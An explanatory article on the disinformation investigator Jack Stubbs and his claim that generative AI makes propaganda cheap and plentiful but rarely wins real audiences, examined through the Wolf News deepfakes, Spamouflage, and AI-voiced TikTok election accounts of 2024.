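# Jack Stubbs on generative AI and disinformation

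## Jack Stubbs and his claim about AI in influence operations

Jack Stubbs is a former Reuters journalist who investigates deception on the internet. He led the intelligence team at Graphika, a New York company that traces covert propaganda on social media, when generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) began to appear in that propaganda. In interviews from 2023 and 2024, he said that the software made propaganda cheap and quick to produce, but that the campaigns he studied rarely reached real people. This was at odds with a widespread fear that AI-generated propaganda would overwhelm elections.

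### From Reuters to Graphika

Stubbs joined Reuters as an intern in July 2013. According to Chris Roush in *Cybersecurity reporter Stubbs departing Reuters*, he spent three years in Moscow as a Russia correspondent and took over the cybersecurity beat in London in May 2018. That beat included covert propaganda. In July 2020 he and Joseph Menn reported that Facebook had suspended a disinformation network with ties to the staff of Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president. That October he reported on a Russian operation that posed as a right-wing news site to target US voters. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which cites both stories, forecasts how AI would help propagandists. It shows what specialists expected before Stubbs began commenting on real cases.

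He joined Graphika as director of investigations and later became a vice president, then chief intelligence officer. Graphika now refers to that last job in the past tense. By 1 October 2025 he was working for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced him that day in *Scams in the Age of AI* (2025) as the member of its Intelligence and Investigations team who leads its work against AI-enabled scams. Fox News interviewed him in the same role in *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*. The exact date of the move is not public. He made his 2023 and 2024 remarks while at Graphika, not as an employee of an AI company.

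John Kelly, a computational social scientist, founded Graphika in 2013. The company maps how accounts connect and looks for groups that act together. It says it works for large companies and research institutions. Carahsoft's *Actionable Open Source Intelligence at Global Scale*, a reseller's sales page, also lists customers in national security, defence and intelligence, and includes generative AI among the threats that Graphika monitors for them. Stubbs has said that AI propaganda mostly fails. Graphika gains little by telling such customers this, which is some reason, though not a strong one, to take his claim seriously.

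### How an influence operation works

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. The message may be true, since the deception is usually about who is speaking.

An operator first needs something to post, either short comments that pass for those of ordinary people or long articles that pass for journalism. The operator then needs personas, invented identities to post it, each with a name, a face and a plausible way of talking. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that paid staff to post propaganda, ran accounts that posed as Black Americans and conservative activists, and its staff wrote directly to members of both groups. Such personas are given away by small slips, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error or a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe.

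The operator then distributes the material through its own accounts and websites, other people's groups and comment sections, and, where possible, real publications. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran a site called Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists placed articles with sympathetic outlets that did not know who was behind them. The scheme was exposed after the invented journalists began to plagiarise one another and an editor asked about it. People linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers for their front publications instead, but the freelancers looked into their employer and that operation was exposed too.

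After all that, somebody outside the operation still has to care.

Generative AI helps influence operations most with content and personas. It can write posts in fluent English or Spanish, in as many versions as the operator wants, and create faces for the personas. It would have prevented the GRU's plagiarism problem. It does much less to get audiences to accept the posts and personas. Graphika's *Ordinary Outrage* describes a network of AI-driven accounts that commented in Telegram channels, using a fixed set of grievances about US policy, Western support for Ukraine and immigration. The accounts attached these grievances to whatever story was being discussed, including a Peruvian police raid that featured the Grinch. In many of the channels, administrators deleted the posts or banned the accounts, or users complained about bots.

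### Three claims in one view

Stubbs seems never to have set out his view in one place. It comes from short remarks on separate cases, chiefly the AI-made newsreaders of early 2023 and the fake American voters of 2024, and he was answering reporters' questions at the time, not proposing a theory. Put together, the remarks amount to this:

1. **Cost.** Generative AI cuts the money and time that an operation spends on each post, image or video.
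2. **Volume.** Operations put out more material as a result.
3. **Audience.** The extra material mostly fails to win authentic engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and follows from real users and not from the operation's own accounts.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. An operator who saves money on writing might keep it, or spend it on better personas, and post no more than before. The claims also need different evidence. The cost claim can mostly be checked against wages and software prices, but investigators can measure volume only by counting what they find. The audience claim is the contentious one, and the word "mostly" makes it harder to refute. A single AI-made video with a million real viewers would be an exception, so it would take a steady run of them to cast doubt on the claim.

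Graphika has taken a similar position since Stubbs left. Its *Cheap Tricks*, from late 2025, reports that operators have handed content and persona creation over to AI, but that their ability to reach organic audiences "remains limited", judging by engagement.

### The forecast of January 2023

Specialists expected the effects on cost and volume before there was much to observe. In October 2021, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory brought together 30 experts to discuss what language models, the AI systems that write text, would do for propagandists. Goldstein and colleagues published the resulting paper in January 2023. They were highly confident that propagandists would find the models useful, but much less sure how. They did not cover images or video, and they described their scenarios as possible, not inevitable.

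They grouped their predictions under actors, behaviour and content, following a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François. On actors, they expected more, and more varied, propagandists because campaigns would become cheaper to start, and a bigger role for firms that run campaigns for hire. On behaviour, they expected campaigns to grow and existing tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before using it on others, to become cheaper. They also expected new tactics, including chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time.

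They made bolder predictions about content. Messages would become more persuasive, since a model can supply the linguistic and cultural knowledge that a foreign propagandist lacks. Propaganda would also become harder to find, because investigators often catch an operation when many of its accounts post the same text, and a model can word every post differently.

One of their open questions was when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public. ChatGPT had come out about six weeks before they published.

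The argument about cost rests on a small calculation. Suppose a propagandist pays staff a wage of *w* per hour, and a writer turns out *H* posts in that hour. Each post then costs *w*/*H*. With a language model the same person reviews posts instead of writing them. If the reviewer gets through *R* posts an hour, each post costs *c* to generate, and a share *p* of them are good enough to use, then each usable post costs (*w*/*R* + *c*)/*p*. Goldstein and colleagues argue that *c* is negligible next to wages if the operator uses a public model, or trains one and reuses it across enough campaigns. The model is then the cheaper option whenever

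*R*/*H* > 1/*p*.

As an invented example, at $20 an hour, a writer who produces ten posts an hour costs $2 a post, while a reviewer who reads a hundred an hour and keeps one in five costs $1 per usable post. At that acceptance rate, the model saves money if the reviewer can read just over five posts in the time it takes to write one. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), by Micah Musser, who co-wrote the earlier paper, works this out at greater length and likewise concludes that a model can be fairly unreliable and still be worth using. Models have improved a great deal since, so *p* for a short social media post is presumably close to 1, and the cost claim looks very safe.

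But the calculation covers only writing. It leaves out the price of accounts, the accounts that platforms remove, and readers.

Stubbs and the forecasters disagree on this point, though less sharply than it may seem. Goldstein and colleagues thought language models might ease three constraints on existing campaigns: resources, the quality of the message, and how easily investigators detect them. They had decent evidence on quality. In one experiment, articles by GPT-3, a 2020 model, were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert propaganda campaigns. But the researchers gave participants the articles to read, whereas a post on a social network has to reach readers first. If Stubbs is right, it is because writing was never the main constraint on these campaigns.

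Some channels do have a built-in reader. In another experiment the paper describes, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the other half. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails only slightly less often than the students', and on others there was no detectable difference. The audience claim is much weaker for a politician's inbox or a public consultation than for a social media feed.

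If AI makes the better operations harder to find, as predicted, the ones that Graphika and the platforms find and measure will tend to be the clumsier ones, and their poor results are weak evidence about the rest. The size of this bias is unclear because nobody has a count of the operations that were missed.

### Reach, engagement and persuasion

All of this depends on what counts as success. Reach is the number of times a platform shows a piece of content or users view it. Engagement is how people respond to the content, by liking, commenting, sharing or following. Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or does, which no platform counts.

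Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Receptivity to Misinformation at Scale on a Social Media Platform*, point out that people who see the same misinformation are not equally likely to believe it, so views and shares give an incomplete picture of its impact. Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares "inadequate proxy measures of social influence". They cite a study that compared Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts with users who had not, and found that the interaction had no substantial effect on political attitudes in late 2017.

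Sometimes the effect is clear without such statistics. In 2016 the same agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. Neither crowd would have been there otherwise. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) makes that kind of comparison the general standard, defining influence as a change in behaviour relative to what would probably have happened without the operation. This seems right in principle, but investigators can rarely apply it because they seldom have a comparison group or see what users do after they engage. Operators have trouble applying it too, and intelligence agencies have at times inflated the results of their own campaigns for bureaucratic gain.

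An operation that convinces no one, or that investigators expose, can also do harm by making people more suspicious of genuine sources, and low engagement does not rule this out.

Investigators who need an answer the same week mostly fall back on how far an operation has travelled. The usual yardstick is the one that Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed in 2020, when he was director of investigations at Graphika. He sorts operations into six categories:

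| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media: mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

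The Breakout Scale's advantage is that anyone can check a rating against public evidence as soon as the posts go up. An operation whose accounts engage only with each other stays in category 1 however many thousands of posts it produces, which fits Stubbs's distinction between output and audience. But Nimmo offered the scale as a way to compare "probable impact", and Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a method that does not require analysts to measure changes in behaviour. An operation moves to category 4 when a newspaper picks up its fake story, whether or not any reader believes it. Only category 6 takes account of anything people did as a result, and a call for violence is enough to qualify even if nobody acts on it.

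Like Stubbs, Nimmo has since moved from Graphika to OpenAI, by way of Meta. OpenAI therefore rates the misuse of its own products on a scale that its own investigator devised. Before the 2024 election, a critic quoted in the Sun Journal complained that Nimmo "has certain incentives to downplay the impact". But in October 2026 OpenAI gave two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, a 4 and a 5. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) describes them as the first high-impact campaigns that the company has reported.

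A more basic objection is that some operations do not seek a large audience. In April 2025 Anthropic, another AI developer, reported that a firm had used its Claude model to run personas for paying clients, and called for new ways to measure campaigns that build relationships and become part of communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* responds to that call, arguing that Nimmo's Breakout Scale works for operations that seek virality but falls short for those that do not need wide exposure. On that scale, a set of AI personas that each befriended a few dozen members of one online forum would be in category 1, even if they won over most of the people they talked to.

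## The Wolf News videos of 2023

Stubbs's earliest known remarks on AI in influence operations concern two short videos. In late 2022 Graphika noticed that Spamouflage, a large pro-China influence operation, had begun posting clips of newsreaders from an outlet called Wolf News. The newsreaders were deepfakes, a term that covers AI-made footage of people who do not exist as well as of real people doing things they never did. These newsreaders were almost certainly invented, and the outlet probably was too. Graphika published *Deepfake It Till You Make It* on 7 February 2023 under the whole team's byline. The report does not mention Stubbs, but he discussed it with reporters.

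### Spamouflage before Wolf News

Graphika had followed the operation since 2019. In *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, published that September, Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) traced a set of YouTube, Twitter and Facebook accounts that attacked the Hong Kong protesters and Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese billionaire. The accounts hid these attacks among cat videos, recipes and landscape photographs, which is why the operation's name combines "spam" and "camouflage". The operators seem to have bought or hijacked many of the accounts. One YouTube channel had more than 796,000 views, almost all of them for old episodes of the British sitcom *The Good Life*, while its first video about Hong Kong got 45 views.

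In June 2020 the operation started making English-language videos with robotic voice-overs. It also gave some of its accounts AI-generated profile pictures. In *Spamouflage Goes to America*, Nimmo, François and colleagues saw no engagement from real users. One channel's 38 videos had 472 views in total.

Some real users did amplify the operation's content soon afterwards. Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng (2021) reported in *Spamouflage Breakout* that these included Venezuela's foreign minister and the former British MP George Galloway. They credited this mainly to a handful of personas that looked and behaved like real people. They also counted more than 1,400 different videos in just under a year, typically released within 36 hours of the news they covered. Spamouflage was therefore fast and prolific well before it used AI newsreaders.

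When Stubbs spoke about Wolf News, Graphika called the operation "state-aligned" but did not say who ran it. Six months later, Rosen (2023) announced in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that Meta had linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement and found it on more than 50 apps. Nimmo, by then at Meta, described it in DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* as the largest known covert influence operation, "though unsuccessful".

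### From paid actors to stock avatars

The Wolf News videos were one and a half to three minutes long and consisted mostly of familiar elements: stock images, borrowed news footage and a robotic English voice. One accused the US government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" on gun violence. The other urged China and the United States to cooperate for the sake of the world economy. The new elements were a male and a female newsreader and a grey-and-white logo of a wolf.

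Graphika's analysts first took the newsreaders for paid actors, a sensible guess since in 2021 they had studied an unconnected operation in Pakistan that hired commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports. They then ran reverse image searches and found the same two people in marketing videos unrelated to China, in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the man introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar. All of the videos came from Synthesia, a London company whose software generates a presenter to read a customer's script. Its website listed the pair as "Anna" and "Jason", two of its stock avatars.

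The search worked because the operators had picked faces that other customers also used. Synthesia also sold custom avatars, and if the operators had used one, there would have been no freight advertisement with the same face to find. Graphika was already watching the network, so it would still have found the videos, but it might have kept believing that the newsreaders were actors.

Synthesia's website said that the company screened all content and did not tolerate political material. According to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*, four people did the monitoring. Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive, took responsibility for the lapse and banned the customers behind Wolf News. But Semafor also quoted him as saying of one of the videos that it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation". He had a point, since a call for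 cooperation between two countries is not false, and the deception lay in who was making it. Synthesia now has a rule that is easier to apply. Only customers with an enterprise plan may use avatars to report current events, and they may not use stock avatars.

### What Stubbs told reporters

The fullest record of his comments is VOA's *Research*, a story by the news agency AFP. Stubbs, then Graphika's vice president of intelligence, told AFP that the company had never seen a state-aligned operation use AI-generated video of a fictitious person to make deceptive political content. He also told the New York Times, "This is the first time we've seen this in the wild," a remark that appears in Graphika's *In the Media*. His claim was limited to the combination of video, an invented person and a state-aligned operation. Operations had used AI-generated faces as profile pictures for years, and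 in 2022 Meta had removed a deepfake of Ukraine's president telling citizens to surrender.

He then played the videos down, telling AFP that Spamouflage mainly spreads low-quality political spam and that these videos were "much the same" despite the sophisticated technology. He said they showed "the limitations of using deepfakes in influence operations" and described deepfakes as "just one tool in an increasingly advanced toolbox". Graphika's report uses almost the same phrase about the toolbox, so it is hard to tell his personal judgement from the company's position.

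Reporters mostly led with the videos' novelty, an angle Stubbs had helped to supply. AFP opened by calling the newsreaders "stunningly real", left Stubbs's doubts to the last lines and never said how few people had watched. Popular Science called the report "startling", though it also described the results as ham-fisted and the apparent audience as small. The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* gave the view count and concluded that the impact was probably limited. Graphika itself had called the videos "low-quality political spam" and complained of grammatical errors throughout the scripts. The press had reason to stress the realism, since the newsreaders had at first fooled Graphika's own analysts, but it did not make up for the poor scripts, and hardly anyone saw the videos.

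### Cost, volume and audience

Graphika thought the main benefit to the operators was efficiency. Synthesia's subscriptions started at $30 a month, and its software could make a video in minutes. If the operators paid for a single month at that price, the newsreaders cost them $15 a video.

An avatar is presumably much cheaper than a human presenter, but it costs more than having no presenter. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022*, which uses Google's name for Spamouflage, notes that the operation had also tried a talk-show format with a real person on camera. Its usual videos had no presenter. For $30, a price any operator could afford, Spamouflage got the look of a newsroom. This supports the cost claim, although Graphika did not know what Spamouflage had spent before and so could not say how much it saved.

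The case provides almost no evidence about volume, because it involved only two videos from an operation that made more than 1,400 in a year. Evidence of AI newsreaders being used in bulk came later. Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, described thousands of YouTube videos and comments that Spamouflage posted in the days before Taiwan's election of January 2024, using synthetic audio and avatars to attack the outgoing president.

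The audience claim has more support, but less than it first seems. None of the videos that Graphika identified had more than 300 views, which is very few by normal standards but not by Spamouflage's. Google disabled 53,177 of the operation's YouTube channels in 2022, and 83% of their videos had fewer than 100 views. A Wolf News video with 250 views would have had a larger audience than most of them. Because Graphika gave only the upper limit of 300, its figures don't show whether the newsreaders increased views slightly, reduced them or made no difference.

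Two videos are also a very small sample. If half of all videos with AI newsreaders found a real audience, two in a row would both fail a quarter of the time. The same network of fake accounts spread both of these videos, so they are closer to one trial than two. Spamouflage had mostly failed to reach people for more than three years before it used AI newsreaders, and it would probably have failed with them even if the technology had been excellent.

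Butler's evidence is better because there is much more of it. The Taiwan campaign got practically no engagement from real users, and several years of experiments with AI-generated images and video had not brought Spamouflage significantly more engagement. One of Butler's figures is weak evidence to the contrary. Of the more than 900,000 videos that Google suspended in 2023, over 65% had fewer than 100 views, compared with 83% the year before, so a larger share reached 100 views. But Butler did not separate the AI-made videos from the rest, and some of the views may have come from the operation's own accounts.

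### The same software in other hands

A fairer test of AI newsreaders would involve an operation that was better at distribution, and something close to this happened in Venezuela in February 2023. Two other Synthesia avatars, Noah and Daren, presented videos for a channel called House of News, in English with Spanish subtitles, claiming that the country's economy was doing well. According to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023), the videos appeared as advertisements on YouTube, went viral on TikTok and then aired on VTV, the state broadcaster. One video promoted the revenue from a baseball tournament, for which no official figures existed. According to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023), a VTV presenter claimed that people across Latin America and in the United States were talking about the numbers.

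Diálogo Américas' *Artificial Intelligence, the Venezuelan Regime's New Scam*, from a US military magazine, cites the newspaper El País as reporting that House of News drew hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube. That is hundreds of times the most any Wolf News video received, though advertisers pay for views, so the number partly reflects a budget. The security firm Nisos identified a likely creator in *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023). It did not tie the channel directly to the government, and judged that it was short-lived and had no significant influence. Still, an appearance on national television would put House of News in category 4 of Nimmo's Breakout Scale, if a state broadcaster counts as mainstream media. Wolf News appeared on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but Graphika reported no pickup beyond the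 operation's own accounts, which would put it in category 2.

Both pairs of newsreaders came from the same software's catalogue, but House of News also had advertising and a friendly broadcaster. This fits Stubbs's view that AI does not provide an audience. It also suggests that his conclusion depended a good deal on which operation he was studying.

Graphika cited another case, in Burkina Faso, as a sign of how quickly others were adopting the method. The people behind it had probably found the same software rather than copied Wolf News, which almost nobody had seen and which Graphika had not yet made public. VICE's *Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup* (2023) describes one video in which an avatar called Alisha introduces herself as a pan-Africanist and asks people to support the military government. The videos circulated on WhatsApp, where outsiders cannot count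 views. A self-described political scientist who supported the government found one there and posted it on Facebook. He told VICE that he had not known it was AI-made. He is only one person, but Graphika reported no similar viewer of the Wolf News videos.

### Poor results now, better fakes later

Although these fakes were crude, Graphika expected deceptive content to improve in quality, to be produced faster and at greater scale, and to become harder to detect. It thought the most effective operators would combine tools, for example by having a language model write the script for an AI newsreader. It noted that its findings on costs matched the specialists' forecast from the previous month.

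Stubbs also expected the tools to improve. In an April interview, PBS News Hour's *How AI is being used to create ‘deepfakes’ online* (2023), he said they were becoming both more sophisticated and available to anyone for "a handful of dollars".

Stubbs thought AI propaganda was achieving little, but he expected the technology to improve. Whether better technology would make the propaganda more effective depends on why Wolf News failed. Graphika attributed Spamouflage's poor engagement to its long-standing trouble producing convincing political content, and Google also named low quality as a likely reason. If they were right, the limitations Stubbs described were temporary, since a language model could have fixed the grammar immediately. But if the obstacle was distribution, better videos would make little difference.

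Spamouflage's history suggests that the videos drew few viewers because of poor distribution rather than poor quality. The operation first reached real people through better personas, while its English was still shaky. Before the Taiwanese election, some of its AI newsreaders looked realistic at first glance, but almost nobody watched those videos either. This evidence is not conclusive, because the Taiwan videos also had awkward wording that suggested machine translation, and nobody seems to have tested whether a well-written Wolf News would draw more viewers.

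Stubbs was less dismissive on PBS than he had been with AFP. When the interviewer asked about the darker possibilities of deepfakes, he brought up the Spamouflage videos and did not mention how few people had seen them. He said it was "very tricky to measure" whether such fakes fool people, and gave a different example, an AI-made picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, which he himself had believed was real. People share a picture like that because it is funny, so it can reach an audience in a way that a lecture on US gun policy cannot.

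Stubbs also raised two harms that view counts don't measure. He told Bloomberg that April that pro-Chinese operations are often "spammy and low quality", but can "flood the information space" with material favourable to the Communist Party. On PBS, he warned of a move towards "zero trust", in which people online can no longer tell what is real and a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. His example was the *Access Hollywood* tape of Donald Trump. If Wolf News contributed to this loss of trust, it was probably through the news coverage, which reached far more people than the videos did.

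## Cheap videos and fake voters in the 2024 US election

In August and September 2024 Stubbs, by then Graphika's chief intelligence officer, commented on two sets of fake accounts that posted about the US presidential election. One set used AI voices to read political falsehoods on TikTok and reached a very large audience. The other set, run by Spamouflage, posed as American voters, mostly on X, and drew almost no audience except through a fake news outlet on TikTok.

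### The 91 TikTok accounts

For The Wall Street Journal's *Foreign TikTok Networks Are Pushing Political Lies to Americans* (2024), reporters set up a dozen automated accounts across the United States and had them browse TikTok's "For You" feed, where an algorithm chooses videos for each user. Some accounts lingered on videos with political hashtags, others on any video from a mainstream news outlet, and together they viewed more than 60,000 videos. The reporters noticed AI voices that kept repeating the same odd phrases, such as "Old Donnie" for Donald Trump. Clues like this led them to 91 accounts pushing political falsehoods from abroad.

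Those accounts posted more than 3,000 new videos in a month, including 152 on the busiest day. One video claimed that Melania Trump had filed for divorce, partly over her husband's body odour (Washington Free Beacon, 2024). Together, the videos collected more than 2.5 million likes and 300,000 comments. TikTok investigated and confirmed that the accounts belonged to several separate operations in China, Vietnam, Nigeria and Iran. It had removed nearly half of them before the newspaper got in touch, but the reporters' automated accounts kept receiving near-identical videos from other accounts.

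Many accounts copied scripts from a handful of YouTube channels, often using a different AI voice. About a third took clips from MeidasTouch, a media network that often criticises Trump, and added sensational captions. PolitiFact had noted that AI-generated audio tends to be cheaper than AI-generated video, so these were probably among the cheapest political videos to make.

Stubbs told the Wall Street Journal that "anyone with $5 and a credit card can do this". He also called the findings "a rat's nest", apparently because spam accounts copy one another so freely that outsiders struggle to tell who runs which. The reporters, not Stubbs, added that algorithms can then carry such lies to "huge audiences". Graphika went further than he did when it publicised the interview. Its *Election 2024* (2024) describes both "creating and disseminating" this material as "an easy lift" for anyone with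 AI and other automation tools. If dissemination is easy too, it is hard to see why AI propaganda should mostly fail.

### What the payment estimate implies

The reporters estimated that the accounts could have made about $10,000 if TikTok paid them 10 cents per thousand views, a rate near the bottom of what it pays creators. This implies a number of views:

$10,000 ÷ $0.10 × 1,000 = 100 million.

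The Washington Free Beacon gives a similar figure from the same investigation, saying that TikTok had suggested the videos to users more than 108 million times. No Wolf News video had passed 300 views.

The videos had a hundred million views, but TikTok plays videos automatically, so many of those viewers were presumably scrolling past. There was still roughly one like for every 40 views and one comment for every 330, though the operators could have faked some of these, and the reporters do not seem to have checked. Better evidence comes from the reporters' own automated accounts, which had no connection to the operators. TikTok showed videos from the 91 accounts to nearly all of the reporters' accounts, sometimes within hours of their creation. The reporters had programmed their accounts to linger on news and politics, so they represent politically interested users, whom a propagandist would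 want to reach, rather than average ones.

Other research found similar cases. A month earlier, *TikTok Content Farms Use AI Voiceovers to Mass-Produce Political Misinformation* (Palmer and Huet, 2024) had described 41 accounts with AI narration in English and French. Over 15 months, they posted 9,784 videos and drew more than 380 million views, or about 39,000 per video. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), a study of 1.35 million TikTok videos about the election, also found coordinated accounts, some using AI voice-overs. This looks like the steady run of exceptions that would cast doubt on the audience claim. The claim is false if it means that cheap AI content in general finds no audience.

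At the assumed payment rate, each video earned only a little over $3 on average, even if all 100 million views went to the 3,000 videos from that one month. Hardly anyone could hire a writer and a narrator for that. AI probably helped these operators mainly by making it worth posting thousands of videos in search of a few popular ones.

### Money-makers and propagandists

Stubbs's defenders could reply that these accounts were mostly not running influence operations. TikTok said some of them were trying to make money. It described a Vietnamese network of about 650 accounts, some of which exploited a scheme that pays creators according to their views. Some accounts also changed sides. One attacked Joe Biden in January and then posted only videos critical of Trump or Republicans. When the reporters tried to contact every account for comment, the only person who answered suggested they buy the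 account. The reporters found no direct evidence that a state was behind any of the accounts.

This reply supports a narrower claim, that the state-linked campaigns Graphika mostly studied rarely reached real people. Someone who is paid by the view should attract more viewers than Spamouflage with the same tools, because they can drop any subject that does badly and copy whatever does well. Spamouflage has to keep attacking Guo Wengui whether or not anyone is interested.

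But the narrower claim is also less reassuring. A viewer who believes a false story about a candidate is misled whatever the poster's motive. The motives were also unclear. TikTok had not determined whether a state backed the Chinese accounts, and governments, including China's, hire private firms for this work. A government could also buy an account that already has an audience, and the one reply to the reporters suggests that this would not be difficult.

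Some of the popular material did carry a government's message. Of the 41 accounts that Palmer and Huet found, 17 regularly posted false pro-Kremlin stories about the war in Ukraine, though nobody established who ran them. On YouTube, a pro-China network called Shadow Play used generative AI to make some 4,500 videos. They had about 120 million views, or around 27,000 each, when The Conversation covered the network. Some of those views may have come from channels promoting one another. One of the network's presenters was a Synthesia avatar, like those in Wolf News. So pro-China AI videos can reach a large audience, even if Spamouflage's rarely did.

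### Spamouflage poses as American voters

Less than a month after the TikTok investigation, Graphika published *The #Americans* (2024), which exposed 15 Spamouflage accounts on X and one on TikTok that claimed to be American citizens or US-focused activists. It also exposed a fake conservative news outlet called Harlan Report. The accounts posted about gun control, homelessness, racial inequality and the war in Gaza, and between them attacked Biden, Trump and Kamala Harris.

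The accounts were not very convincing. One had the bio "is the present America still our America?" Another, supposedly an anti-war activist, blamed three weeks of silence on a "depression relapse". A third, supposedly a journalism student with "no home in America", posted a note about a utility bill in Chinese and then deleted it. One account set up an X community called "NO WAR", but 11 of its 25 members were from the same set of 15 accounts.

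A language model would have prevented some of these mistakes, and ChatGPT had been available for almost two years. Graphika judged that some of the operation's content was "almost certainly" AI-generated, a phrase it reserves for probabilities of 95% to 99%. But it did not indicate that AI was central to the fake voters, so their failure is only weak evidence about AI propaganda.

Harlan Report did better. Its X account posed first as a New York military veteran, then as a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally as a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. For a while it used a profile picture that was probably AI-generated, and the same face had already appeared in a Spamouflage-linked video attacking Biden. The outlet's videos showed little sign of AI and were mostly clips from real American news broadcasts with a sentence in capital letters across the top. One video mocking Biden, posted on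 TikTok in July, got 1.5 million views, and several others got far more views than Spamouflage's videos usually do.

Stubbs promoted the report widely. In *China-linked 'Spamouflage' network of fake social media users mimics Americans* (Klepper, 2024), he told the Associated Press that Spamouflage had "become more aggressive" in trying to sway American political conversations. He gave his fullest comments to NPR, in Michigan Public's *China is pushing divisive political messages online using fake U.S. voters* (2024). He called Spamouflage a "high volume, low impact" operation that could expect an occasional hit, and doubted that "throwing spaghetti at the wall" would bring lasting success. These comments were about Spamouflage's long-standing methods, not its use of AI.

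The remark bears on AI indirectly, because AI makes each video cheaper to produce. Suppose that one video in a thousand takes off, and that each video's chances are independent of the others'. An operator who posts 100 videos then has about a 10% chance of at least one hit, while an operator who posts 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Klepper likewise called influence operations "often a numbers game". Stubbs may still be right that scattered hits don't add up to much, since a viewer who laughs at one clip about Biden's age may never see the account again. But if posting more videos produces more hits, and AI lets operators post more, then the claim about audiences gets weaker the more AI lowers costs.

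Posting in volume helps more on some platforms than on others. Spamouflage's one big success came on TikTok, as did the success of the 91 accounts. TikTok's feed readily shows people videos from strangers, so an unknown account can reach millions if the algorithm promotes one of its clips. A persona on X that poses as a voter probably depends more on replies and reshares, which Spamouflage's personas were bad at getting. Harlan Report posted videos in the same style on both platforms, yet Graphika singled out only the TikTok account for its views. This is a single case, but it suggests that the choice of platform mattered more than the use of AI.

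Stubbs sounded more worried on The Active Measures Newsletter Podcast that autumn. Graphika's *Spamouflage* (2024) quotes him as saying "this is a big and credible threat", and then asking that discussion of Chinese campaigns stay "grounded in objective, fact-based analysis". According to the listing for the episode, *Spamouflage with Jack Stubbs*, he also discussed how to inform the public without helping the propagandists.

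"Big and credible" and "low impact" can both be true if the first describes the operation's size and intentions and the second its results so far. Stubbs had told NPR that the accounts in the report were only "one small sliver of this wider operation". But "big" is a strong word for a campaign that had mostly failed to find an audience, and the page that quotes it also promotes Graphika's subscription service. His remarks to NPR are probably the better guide to what he thought the evidence showed.

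### AI pundits with real viewers

By 2026 the methods of the TikTok accounts had spread, and Graphika was documenting their success. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), which Graphika published in July after Stubbs had left, found over 300 accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites in which AI-made experts discussed world affairs. About half used recurring invented personas, one of whom appeared on 154 channels and became a meme. More than 140 YouTube channels instead used deepfakes of real people, including the television host Rachel Maddow.

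These channels attracted views, subscribers, comments and questions, even though most of the YouTube videos carried a label saying that AI had generated or altered them. Sadek and Turner thought money was a possible motive, but could not identify the operators or confirm that the channels were connected. Much of the commentary was factual, with recurring anti-Western and pro-China themes. YouTube had removed over 200 of the channels by the time Sadek and Turner published.

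In late 2025 Graphika still said that influence operations had limited ability to reach organic audiences. That is consistent with *Pundit by Prompt* if the people who make money from AI videos and the people who make propaganda are different groups. But nobody has shown that they are, and a channel that makes its money from advertising while praising China could belong to both.

Some view counts in this area may overstate the audience for AI-generated videos. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined 26 channels that mixed real news about Ukraine and other conflicts with invented events, such as the destruction of the port of Mykolaiv. DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, classed their output as AI slop, or low-quality AI-made content produced in bulk. The channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, but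 one channel accounted for over a billion of them. Some of the channels were years old, and DFRLab suspected that their operators had converted them into content farms in 2025, so an unknown share of the views may come from earlier videos. Advertisements ran on the videos, though DFRLab could not tell whether the operators got any of the money.

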